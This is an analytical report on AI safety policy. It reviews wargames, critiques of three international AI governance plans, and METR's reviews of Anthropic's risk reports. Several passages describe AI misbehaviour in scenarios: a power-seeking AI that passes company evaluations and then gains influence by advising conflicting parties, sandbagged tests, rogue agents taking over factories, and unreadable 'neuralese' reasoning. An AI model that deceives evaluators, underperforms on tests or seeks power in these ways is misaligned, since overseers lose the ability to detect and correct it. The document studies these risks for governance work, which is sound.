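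*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a wargame, the first in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until the second turn, set a week later, when investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

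In the first turn, the right response depended on the culprit:

- If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

A government can't mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

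They also found that they lacked basic tools and that nobody had a response plan. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but had no way to do so, and they weren't sure a general shutdown was possible. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors. Most of the people able to analyse a rogue model work for private companies.

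The same crisis would strain the sample plan. Clause 4 lets a state punish a partner that it believes has broken the agreement, and after an unexplained attack, a state would be under great pressure to use the clause against the one country whose help might be essential. If the states set up a joint team to investigate AI incidents when they sign, they could turn to it before punishing a partner.

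The four runs had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The third run had one official among its 12 players, while all 11 players in the fourth were officials. Because Smith and colleagues pool the runs, a reader can't tell whether officials decided differently from analysts. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. They say they will need more runs before judging which policies are best.

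The exercise was also bound to produce a list of missing capabilities, because one of its research questions was which capabilities the players wished they had. The players didn't have to fund these capabilities or choose between them. The informative part of the list is the capabilities that came up in every run, including the ability to shut down particular systems.

RAND has since extended the series. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players asked for better biological surveillance and early warning, among other things. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT,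 a fictional AI model the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Girven, who works on the series, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations.

### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project also runs games. According to its *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The project has run more than 30 games in all, for congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A standard game takes four hours and has eight to fourteen players.

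The game starts in April 2027 of the earlier scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because it is the last point they feel able to predict with any confidence, and because governments will start to consider extreme measures after it. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war.

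The games and the scenario are not independent evidence for each other. The designers use games to help write the scenario, then use it as the starting position for more games. If players keep racing from that position, this is evidence that the position is dangerous, but not that the world will reach it.

One player has described two games with different assumptions about who takes the danger seriously. The first resembled Plan A. The American president was more alarmed and more competent than the organisers expect in reality and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was alarmed and competent while everyone else behaved roughly as the organisers expect, and the AIs won easily.

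The player attributes the results to bargaining power. In the first game, America would probably win the race if the talks failed, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, and it could not persuade even Brazil to back a counter-proposal. In the second game, China wanted the pause but had less compute and fewer allies, so it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't see the danger.

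This finding shows whose reluctance would sink the Plan A deal and why the other side's enthusiasm can't make up for it. It also partly answers the complaint that *AI 2040* assumes the politics it needs, because the second game drops that assumption. But there were only two games, and one of the project's staff thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, so an earlier start might have produced a different result.

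In the second game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. Taiwan immediately became more important, because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining compute. For example, if the world's stock equals 36 months of production, one month's output adds about 3 per cent. If strikes destroy four-fifths of that stock, one month's output adds about 14 per cent. Under *AI 2040*, owners would destroy their chips if the deal collapsed. That would also make control of the chip factories more valuable, so the planners need to decide what happens to the factories too.

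In the same game, AI companies' tests failed to catch an AI that wanted power. The evaluators looked for flagrantly bad behaviour, and the AI passed because it kept to certain ethical limits. It then gained influence mostly by advising people who were in conflict with one another. The player doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these games, where somebody has to decide how persuasive an AI is.

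### What were the companies rehearsing?

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026), Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

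A rehearsal meant to protect the public would test how quickly a company could recognise that its model was involved, cut off the agents responsible without also cutting off a hospital, and give the government what it needed to trace the attack. RAND's players needed this kind of help from AI companies. If the company were rehearsing to protect its own position, it would focus on who gets the blame and what Congress does next.

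The report is mostly about the second kind. According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expected divided parties and a fragile economy to make that difficult.

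The available evidence does not show that the companies ignored public safety. Briefing legislators before a crisis may lead to better laws, and OpenAI's statement is compatible with exercises of either kind. But the companies have not published the scenarios or results, so outsiders cannot check. The clearest sign that a rehearsal served the public would be a change in the company, such as a tested procedure for switching off one group of agents. Requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI already has support in both parties and from some of the industry. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system, but the companies are well placed to find out how much of such a switch would work.

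In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) sees the rehearsals as the latest version of an old script from debates about cybersecurity. In the script, disaster is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington will act only in the aftermath, unless fear of the scenario makes it act first. Journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the threat. He calls such exercises a "useful fiction", a story that a company wants a particular audience, in this case Congress, to hear.

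The history supports part of Lawson's case. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached 100 million Americans. RAND later named its method after the film and applied it to cyberattacks. In a scenario from a 1996 study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response.

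One wrong story about Iran doesn't show that the AI companies are wrong, and Lawson agrees that planning for uncertain dangers is worthwhile. His stronger point is that when the organisers write the catastrophe into the opening briefing, nothing the players do can show that it is likely. The same is true of Robot Insurgency, whose players met rogue AI agents because the designers put them there. A legislator who hears about either exercise should ask for separate evidence that the event could happen, and treat the exercise only as information about how ready people are.

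### Possible, but how often?

A single game can show that a failure is possible if each step is something a real actor could do. One run of the "Optimal China" game was enough to show that destroying data centres makes chip factories more valuable. Games are also good at showing how people reason, as when RAND's players discovered that their three responses were mutually exclusive. Planners can use both kinds of result to revise individual clauses of a plan.

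How often a failure happens in a wargame depends directly on the umpire's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how often the failure would happen in reality. For example, the developer with the 990 undeclared chips needs almost eight months to reach the sample plan's cap, so the run takes three turns of three months. If the umpire gives the inspectors a 30 per cent chance of noticing in each turn, the run stays secret in 0.7³, or 34 per cent, of games. If the umpire assumes 10 per cent instead, it stays secret in 73 per cent, even if the players behave identically.

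Umpires also decide many questions that the rules don't cover. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed over how to resolve a government's attempt to nationalise a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe. One person who played an AI Futures game and a much shorter one wished both had tested players' ideas accurately instead of relying on a busy organiser's quick decisions. An umpire can rescue a favoured plan, as critics say happened in the American military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002.

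Small samples make rare failures easy to miss. A failure with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each game has a 66 per cent chance of never appearing in four games (0.9⁴). Common failures are also hard to measure. If a failure appears in all four games, its true rate could still be as low as 47 per cent, since 0.47⁴ is about 5 per cent. In theory, the 10 per cent failure would have only about a 1 per cent chance of never appearing in 43 games.

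However, that calculation treats the games as independent draws from the real world. Three people ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising under much the same rules. More games of that kind would show more precisely how such players behave under such umpires, but governments may behave very differently. Language models could play thousands of games, but the same problem would apply to their results.

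Some of this can be fixed. An organiser can write down the odds before play starts and publish them with the results, so that critics can substitute their own. Two umpires can run the same plan separately. People who were not in the room can code the recordings. It would help most to alter one thing at a time between games, as the AI Futures Project's two games nearly did. For the sample plan, one group of officials could play the case of the overheated site with the present clause 4, and a second group could play it with a clause that sends disputed evidence to a joint panel within ten days. Repeating this with a few more groups would give the planners some idea of whether the panel helps, but not of how often such disputes would arise.

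## What did outside critics find in the published plans?

Outside critics can spend weeks on a plan's text, whereas players in a wargame have a few hours and have to act on it. Critics can also compare the plan with what governments have done before and publish objections for its authors to answer. Three plans have had this kind of attention. ControlAI helped to organise a contest to attack *A Narrow Path*, and security researchers wrote articles about the deterrence scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A detailed objection to *AI 2040* appeared within a day of its release, and the plan's authors were soon arguing with readers in comment sections.

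### A contest to break *A Narrow Path*

Apart Research and ControlAI held their sprint in mid-June 2025 as a hackathon, in which entrants produce work in a short time and reviewers comment on it. Entrants red-teamed the six policies of Phase 0. Among other things, these would ban AIs that improve other AIs, ban systems that can escape the environment they run in, and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would enforce the rules and, in extreme cases, could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

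One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six policies in order, and Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary. The entrant tightened some vague definitions, then objected that the policies on AI capabilities were technically unsound, that states had too little reason to join the treaty, that the licensing system was inequitable, and that the plan made no provision for unforeseen events. The entrant proposed starting oversight at chip manufacture and halting work on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, but wrote that even then nobody could guarantee preventing superintelligence for 20 years.

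That last point matters most to ControlAI, because Phase 0 is meant to secure 20 years. Several of the others are hard to act on because they are so brief. The criticism "inequitable", for example, would be a finding if the critic said which developer would fail to get a licence and under which rule. The proposed halt would also worsen a problem the entrant raised, since states that already have too little reason to join would have to give up more. The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted two issues, the missing incentives and sandbagging (an AI deliberately doing badly on a test), but didn't say what ControlAI should change.

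*Local detours on a narrow path* takes the opposite approach and examines who would carry out the treaty in one country, China. It identifies four assumptions that could fail there, and for each it gives a short story of the failure and proposes a fix.

The plan wants national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". A critic argues that in China, central government, local government and industry can all put pressure on a regulator. In the critic's scenario, a regulator tolerates an under-reported training run, then a sandbagged test, and the concessions add up until a laboratory is close to superintelligence. The main example is Ant Group, the payments company whose share sale the securities regulator blocked at the last minute in 2020, after its founder had criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. In that case the regulator obeyed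 politicians by being stricter, so an obedient regulator might be an advantage if Beijing wanted the treaty to work. Consistent with this, the critic proposes asking for competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside agencies inside Party-led ministries.

The objection about local government has the best evidence. Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, so they may protect a successful laboratory by delaying inspections and filtering what reaches the regulator. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when the central government bypassed them with its own inspection teams. Distrust of a signatory's local officials is hard to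 write into a treaty, so the author suggests that the international body offer those officials equipment and training, which would also let its staff see what is happening locally.

In the third story, a laboratory itself evades the rules. It trains several "shards", each below the licensing threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merges them after passing an audit. The term is a little misleading, because sharding normally means splitting one model across many machines, which doesn't reduce the total computation. The scheme works only if the regulator counts each piece separately, a loophole that the premortem also found in the sample plan. The author also points out a problem that is harder to fix, which is that compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. By 2025, Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 were approaching Western models that had used far more training compute, and developers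 could also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. The author suggests saving copies of a model regularly during training, checking training logs cryptographically, and building security features into chips. All of these measures depend on Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators to implement them and on officials to check.

Finally, China's reasons to comply may weaken as it makes more of its own chips, because it would have less to lose from being cut off from imports. The author cites North Korea, which stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could build nuclear weapons, and the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. The author would introduce the incentives earlier,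 with sanctions for leaving and, for members, access to advanced chips and a promised share of the profits from any safe and very capable AI.

Two of these repairs conflict. More Party control would help against local officials, and the author suggests using the Party committees already inside technology firms. But it would also put more of the enforcement under the national leadership, whose own defection is the fourth problem. The author acknowledges this conflict and is unsure whether to recommend central control. The author ends by warning readers not to conclude that an agreement with China is impossible, partly because the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle.

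### Can a state see what it is supposed to deter?

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers less guidance for regulators and more for intelligence agencies. Critics have challenged all three assumptions that its threat of sabotage depends on: that a state will notice a rival's bid for dominance, that both states will know roughly what counts as one, and that the sabotage will not start a war.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may struggle to detect a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Satellites and spies can find large data centres, but a better algorithm leaves fewer traces, and the strength of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model came as a surprise in January 2025. A state that relies on the wrong signals may miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a project that was no threat.

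An invented example shows how serious the second error could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is really making a bid, and that a state's intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 per cent of years with a bid and 10 per cent of years without one. The chance of a true alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so about 70 per cent of alarms would be false. Even a good service will produce many false alarms whenever real bids are rare.

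David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines than the strategy provided. If the line is the point at which AI systems take over their own improvement, a rival that learns somebody has crossed it may have little time left to respond. An earlier line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, gives more time, but each state would then have to threaten sabotage over work that might be harmless.

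*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's plan, explains why this is harder than nuclear deterrence. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can do so. The essay describes a hypothetical in which the only sign of a launch is a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", deciding that one has probably happened. There is no equivalent of radar for dangerous AI research, so a government would have to rely on something like that panel.

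In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts first, to stop a project its rival has not yet finished, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. A rival that believes its project was lawful and peaceful will see the sabotage as the first attack.

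Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), also in AI Frontiers. They argued that deterrence can work with imperfect knowledge and that the alternatives are worse. The strategy also offers a range of responses, so a state that isn't sure can start with something milder than a strike. This is a reasonable answer on escalation, because a mistaken cyberattack on a training run is easier to forgive than a mistaken missile strike. It helps less with red lines, because a state that begins with small acts of sabotage on weak evidence will sabotage many harmless projects, and its rival will have trouble telling a warning about AI from ordinary hostility.

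In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, Hendrycks also complained that *AI 2040* had used a version of his idea, MAIM, without citing it. He pointed out that about a third of the original account of MAIM deals with verification and with how several countries could operate it together. One of the planners called the missing citation an oversight and promised a footnote.

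### Idle compute in *AI 2040*

That version is an easier case than MAIM, because under *AI 2040* each state lets the other's inspectors in. It still drew the most detailed objection to the plan. Tom Davidson makes that objection in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

*AI 2040* holds back improvements in algorithms while letting the world build more chips. It tries to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Davidson calculates that the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By his reading of the planners' estimates, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 5² = 25 times faster than without the extra chips if the deal collapsed in 2033, and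 5⁴ = 625 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

These figures depend heavily on the number five. With the planners' own range of 3.5 to 8, the speed-up in 2033 could be from 12 to 64 times. A reader of the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objected that some steps take time however many chips a project has. If a researcher has to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more compute doesn't shorten the wait. If such steps made up only 5 per cent of the original year, the process would still take at least 18 days. The objection rules out the 14-hour figure, but it barely helps the plan, because 18 days is very little time for two governments to agree on a response.

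The stockpile includes algorithms as well as chips. In the scenario, companies publish new algorithms, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries would be able to do this as the decade went on, and each might be tempted to move first out of fear of the others.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. If the risk was 10 per cent and a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, the plan's failure could make things much worse.

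The planners' main protection is to keep each state's data centres where its rival could destroy them, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. American and Chinese chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. Davidson doubts that a state could detect a breach quickly enough, or destroy the chips before its rival moved troops in to defend them, but he worries most that it might choose not to destroy them.

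If America cheats, China can destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it can keep its data centres and join the race. Destroying them would leave China further behind. America could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the strike, and each country would still have some older chips in storage that the other couldn't reach. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and America has 35 per cent, but China has only 8 per cent of the chips in storage and America has 80 per cent. China would go from a bit more than half as much compute as America to a tenth. It would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild everything and which by then make up most of the economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and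 thinks the pressure against carrying out this threat would be far greater.

He suggests several fixes. America could agree to keep its armed forces away from its own data centres. As the stockpile grew, governments could also hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres on detecting a breach, without human approval. This would deal with hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone looked at the evidence. It would also require governments to trust AI systems with weapons during a pause meant to establish whether such systems can be trusted.

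Davidson's larger alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. There would then be fewer chips to race with if the deal fails. But improvements in algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting systems may be harder to check. Systems that improve by running bigger models can keep reasoning in readable text, whereas better algorithms may produce "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he would freeze chips first because governments could easily build more later. If they started by building chips, they would have to destroy enormously valuable factories to switch.

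This last argument is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on the speed-up figures. Davidson raised the objection on a draft, before publication, and Zvi Mowshowitz points to the planners' discussion of it and to mutually assured compute destruction as their answer. The day after release, the planners asked for a version that limits compute instead, and the AI Futures Project said such a version would also be easier to enforce. They have not adopted the change, but they accept that Davidson's approach might be better than theirs.

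One reader went further and proposed dismantling the whole supply chain, including the chip factories and the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. The reader estimated that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the deal failed. A planner replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The drawback was that a secret project with 100,000 chips could matter a lot in a world without data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

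### Who settles a dispute?

*AI 2040* describes a disagreement in 2031 over a Chinese company's progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

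*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this agreement is incomplete, because the plan describes in detail how each state could destroy the other's compute but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. The essay asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Treaties normally narrow the range of things the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to give weaker countries outcomes that they couldn't get by force.

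The author also doubts that the planners could easily fill the gap. If there are only two members, nobody can break a tie, and neither Washington nor Beijing will want to give a third country the deciding vote. Without rules, there is no reason to expect governments to keep making wise decisions, as they do in the story.

One of the planners answered that they had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had it about right. The planner said that even without a procedure, open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, and that they would gladly adopt a better proposal. The critic replied that governments would not sign without a procedure. A leader would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one, because a rival could use the power to destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. China might do so if its economy depended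 less on chips than America's. Beijing might also worry about what an unstable American president would do.

The critic has the stronger argument. The planners need both governments to sign a threat to most of their economies, which makes a procedure important even though an agreement without one could be better than no agreement. A procedure can be useful without a casting vote. The joint panel suggested for the sample plan would only have to examine disputed evidence by a fixed date, and a rule could require the company to stop the experiment in question until the panel reported. Each state would keep its final say, and both would know what happens during the first ten days.

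### Publishing the algorithms

Some readers objected that the plan's requirement that developers publish their research would spread dangerous knowledge. One argued that most technical progress comes from people giving ideas away, so the best way to slow AI down would be to restrict publication to researchers with security clearance, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, asked what would happen if somebody then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know about it and each could run it in secret. The reader replied that this would still be very bad but better than everyone having it, and that any delay was worthwhile.

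Another reader objected that publication can't be undone, which is harder to answer. If governments later decide that secrecy was safer, the algorithms will already be public, so a cautious planner should prefer arrangements that can be reversed. Davidson's case for freezing chips first rests on the same principle.

Another criticism was that companies would stop paying for research that competitors could copy immediately. The planners see this as an advantage because they want progress to come mainly from adding chips. But a company might still invest to be first, and letting researchers publish might help it recruit them. According to a podcast host who interviewed him, Romeo Dean, one of the planners, found this argument persuasive and said that slowing algorithmic progress would fall mostly to regulators. That is a real concession, because the slowdown would then depend mainly on officials'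 decisions instead of an incentive that operates by itself.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence makes the best case for publication. Outside scientists would no longer have to guess in advance which facts about a company's training methods might matter, and once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, anyone could check whether companies had stopped. Its author, who evaluates AI companies for a living, also acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that America would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited arrangement that relies on auditors. The planners themselves have asked for research on "filtered transparency", which companies might accept more readily and which would keep some algorithms from spreading.

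### Officials who explain the evidence away

People have to interpret the evidence that all this monitoring produces. An official decides whether missing compute is a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound. Threatening to destroy data centres may discourage a government from cheating on purpose, but it doesn't stop a regulator from honestly convincing himself that a worrying result is harmless. The planners' own appendix on how the deal might fail describes several such people, including regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and decision-makers who approve risky systems because they want them to succeed.

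A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion described how this might look. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the model has also become cleverer. America's AI regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a data centre harming fish. By the time it opens talks with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique and nothing terrible has happened, so no one pursues the matter. A month later, there are signs that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their users. The regulator takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war. The reader guessed that this system could at most halve the pace of progress, and would reward the countries most willing to bend the rules.

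The story is partly a joke, but it describes a specific fault. No single delay in it is unreasonable, and nobody ever has to decide by a deadline or explain a decision to do nothing. The planners reply in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the evidence behind a ban would be public and that anyone could check the regulators' work. That would help if a regulator hid a result, but it would help less here, because the academics had already noticed the problem and written to the regulator.

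One suggested fix is a code of conduct in which leaders promise in advance to tell the truth and admit mistakes. This would be easy to adopt, but it would give an official who ignores a warning no new reason to act. A deadline would be more useful. The treaty could require a pause if a particular test score passed an agreed level, unless the regulator published a reason for continuing within two weeks. Officials could still convince themselves of a bad reason, but they would have to publish it for hostile experts to read.

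### The same faults in three plans

The three plans propose very different things, and their critics mostly worked separately. They still found many of the same weaknesses.

| Weakness | *A Narrow Path* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is late or ambiguous | Local officials filter what regulators see | A state may miss an advance in algorithms, or attack a harmless project | Detecting a breach may take days, and officials may explain warnings away |
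| It is unclear who decides, or on what basis | Regulators answer to politicians they are supposed to restrain | Rivals may disagree about the red line | Two leaders bargain over each case |
| A government may not want to carry out its part | China has less reason to comply once it makes its own chips | Sabotage could start a war | Punishing a cheat means destroying much of both economies |
| Compute is a poor measure of danger | Smaller training runs produce strong models | Algorithms are harder to see than data centres | Banned algorithms are ready for anyone who leaves the deal |

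The row about governments' willingness deserves the most attention from planners. Better inspections and chip security would improve the evidence, and a treaty can specify who decides, but a clause that makes a state carry out a threat that would hurt it badly is much harder to write. The sample plan avoids the extreme form of this problem by using mild penalties, but these may not deter anyone.

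The planners already knew about some of these weaknesses. ControlAI had planned for defection, though its critic thought the plan addressed it too late in the sequence, and Hendrycks and his co-authors had discussed verification. The *AI 2040* planners knew about the idle chips and the risk that the deal would fall apart. For such faults, a critic contributes by showing that the existing answer is inadequate, as Davidson did by working out what China would gain and lose by keeping its promise. The planners deliberately left out a dispute procedure and defended that choice.

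The recorded changes are smaller than the objections. The planners promised Hendrycks a footnote and asked for work on variants of their plan. They told a critic who feared surveillance that Plan A would still work reasonably well if AI companies could keep far fewer records of private users' conversations, and even if developers could release their trained models. They also admitted to Séb Krier, an otherwise hostile critic, that they don't love their proposed heavy tax on AI persuasion, which he had called absurd. None of this changed the plan's main mechanism. That is hardly surprising, since the planners had spent months writing the plan and these objections came only in the first weeks after publication. Davidson's comments came earlier, on the draft, but they did not change the decision to keep adding chips.

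The contest's main contribution was to get somebody to work out details that an ordinary argument tends to skip. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader objected that the planners treat China as a single actor, although the leaders who would sign the deal might lose power even if the country gained. Another participant replied that those leaders would lose more if America won the race, and the exchange ended there. The sprint entry about China starts from much the same objection, but it identifies which officials would have a reason to obstruct the treaty, gives a case in which such officials did so, and describes what stopped them. Having a fixed plan to critique also helped, because both entrants had to address particular policies rather than just argue about whether a treaty was desirable.

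The public argument over *AI 2040*, however, got the planners to answer, and the critics could answer back. The exchange about disputes is useful mainly because of the second round, in which the critic explained why a missing procedure would put governments off signing. A reviewer's one-sentence comment on a contest entry can't draw out that kind of explanation. An organiser could combine the benefits of a contest and a public argument by requiring the planners to reply in writing to each serious entry, saying what they will change or why they won't, and then letting the entrant respond once more.

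## What can reviewers with inside access add?

The critics of *AI 2040* could work from a long public text, but a company's safety plan is harder to judge from outside because it depends on evidence the company keeps private. The company also decides when its models are capable enough to need the safeguards it promised. A reviewer with inside access reads the evidence for that decision and publishes an opinion on it. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

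### The terms of a review

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR's reviewers read drafts with and without redactions for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so they knew what the public version left out.

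METR and Anthropic have to settle the scope of each review. METR has often reviewed a single section of a report, so it can easily miss a fault in another section. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded the verdict it had given in February. METR's published review of the February report had covered only the section on automated research.

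Reviewers also need a standard, and METR's is whether the company has presented enough evidence and reasoned rigorously. METR also recommends ways to reduce the risk. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) shows a limit of this standard. Anthropic's February argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether the company was right to withhold it.

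Reviewers' right to publish has changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They had seen nothing beyond the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

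In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto what they published. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### A sound conclusion with poor evidence

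In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

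METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A planner should want a reviewer to assess a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it, as METR did. If METR had judged only the risk, Anthropic could have used the same weak survey again for a more capable model.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original review. Otherwise, a company could quietly correct a draft and appear never to have made the mistake. In March, METR (2026) had also published separate reviews of two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

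METR had said the February argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up progress. By July, Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold defined by the size of that speedup. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, though the timing alone doesn't show it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report was the first test of that threshold. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97.

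The public sentence was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and two was the number that mattered under the company's policy. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

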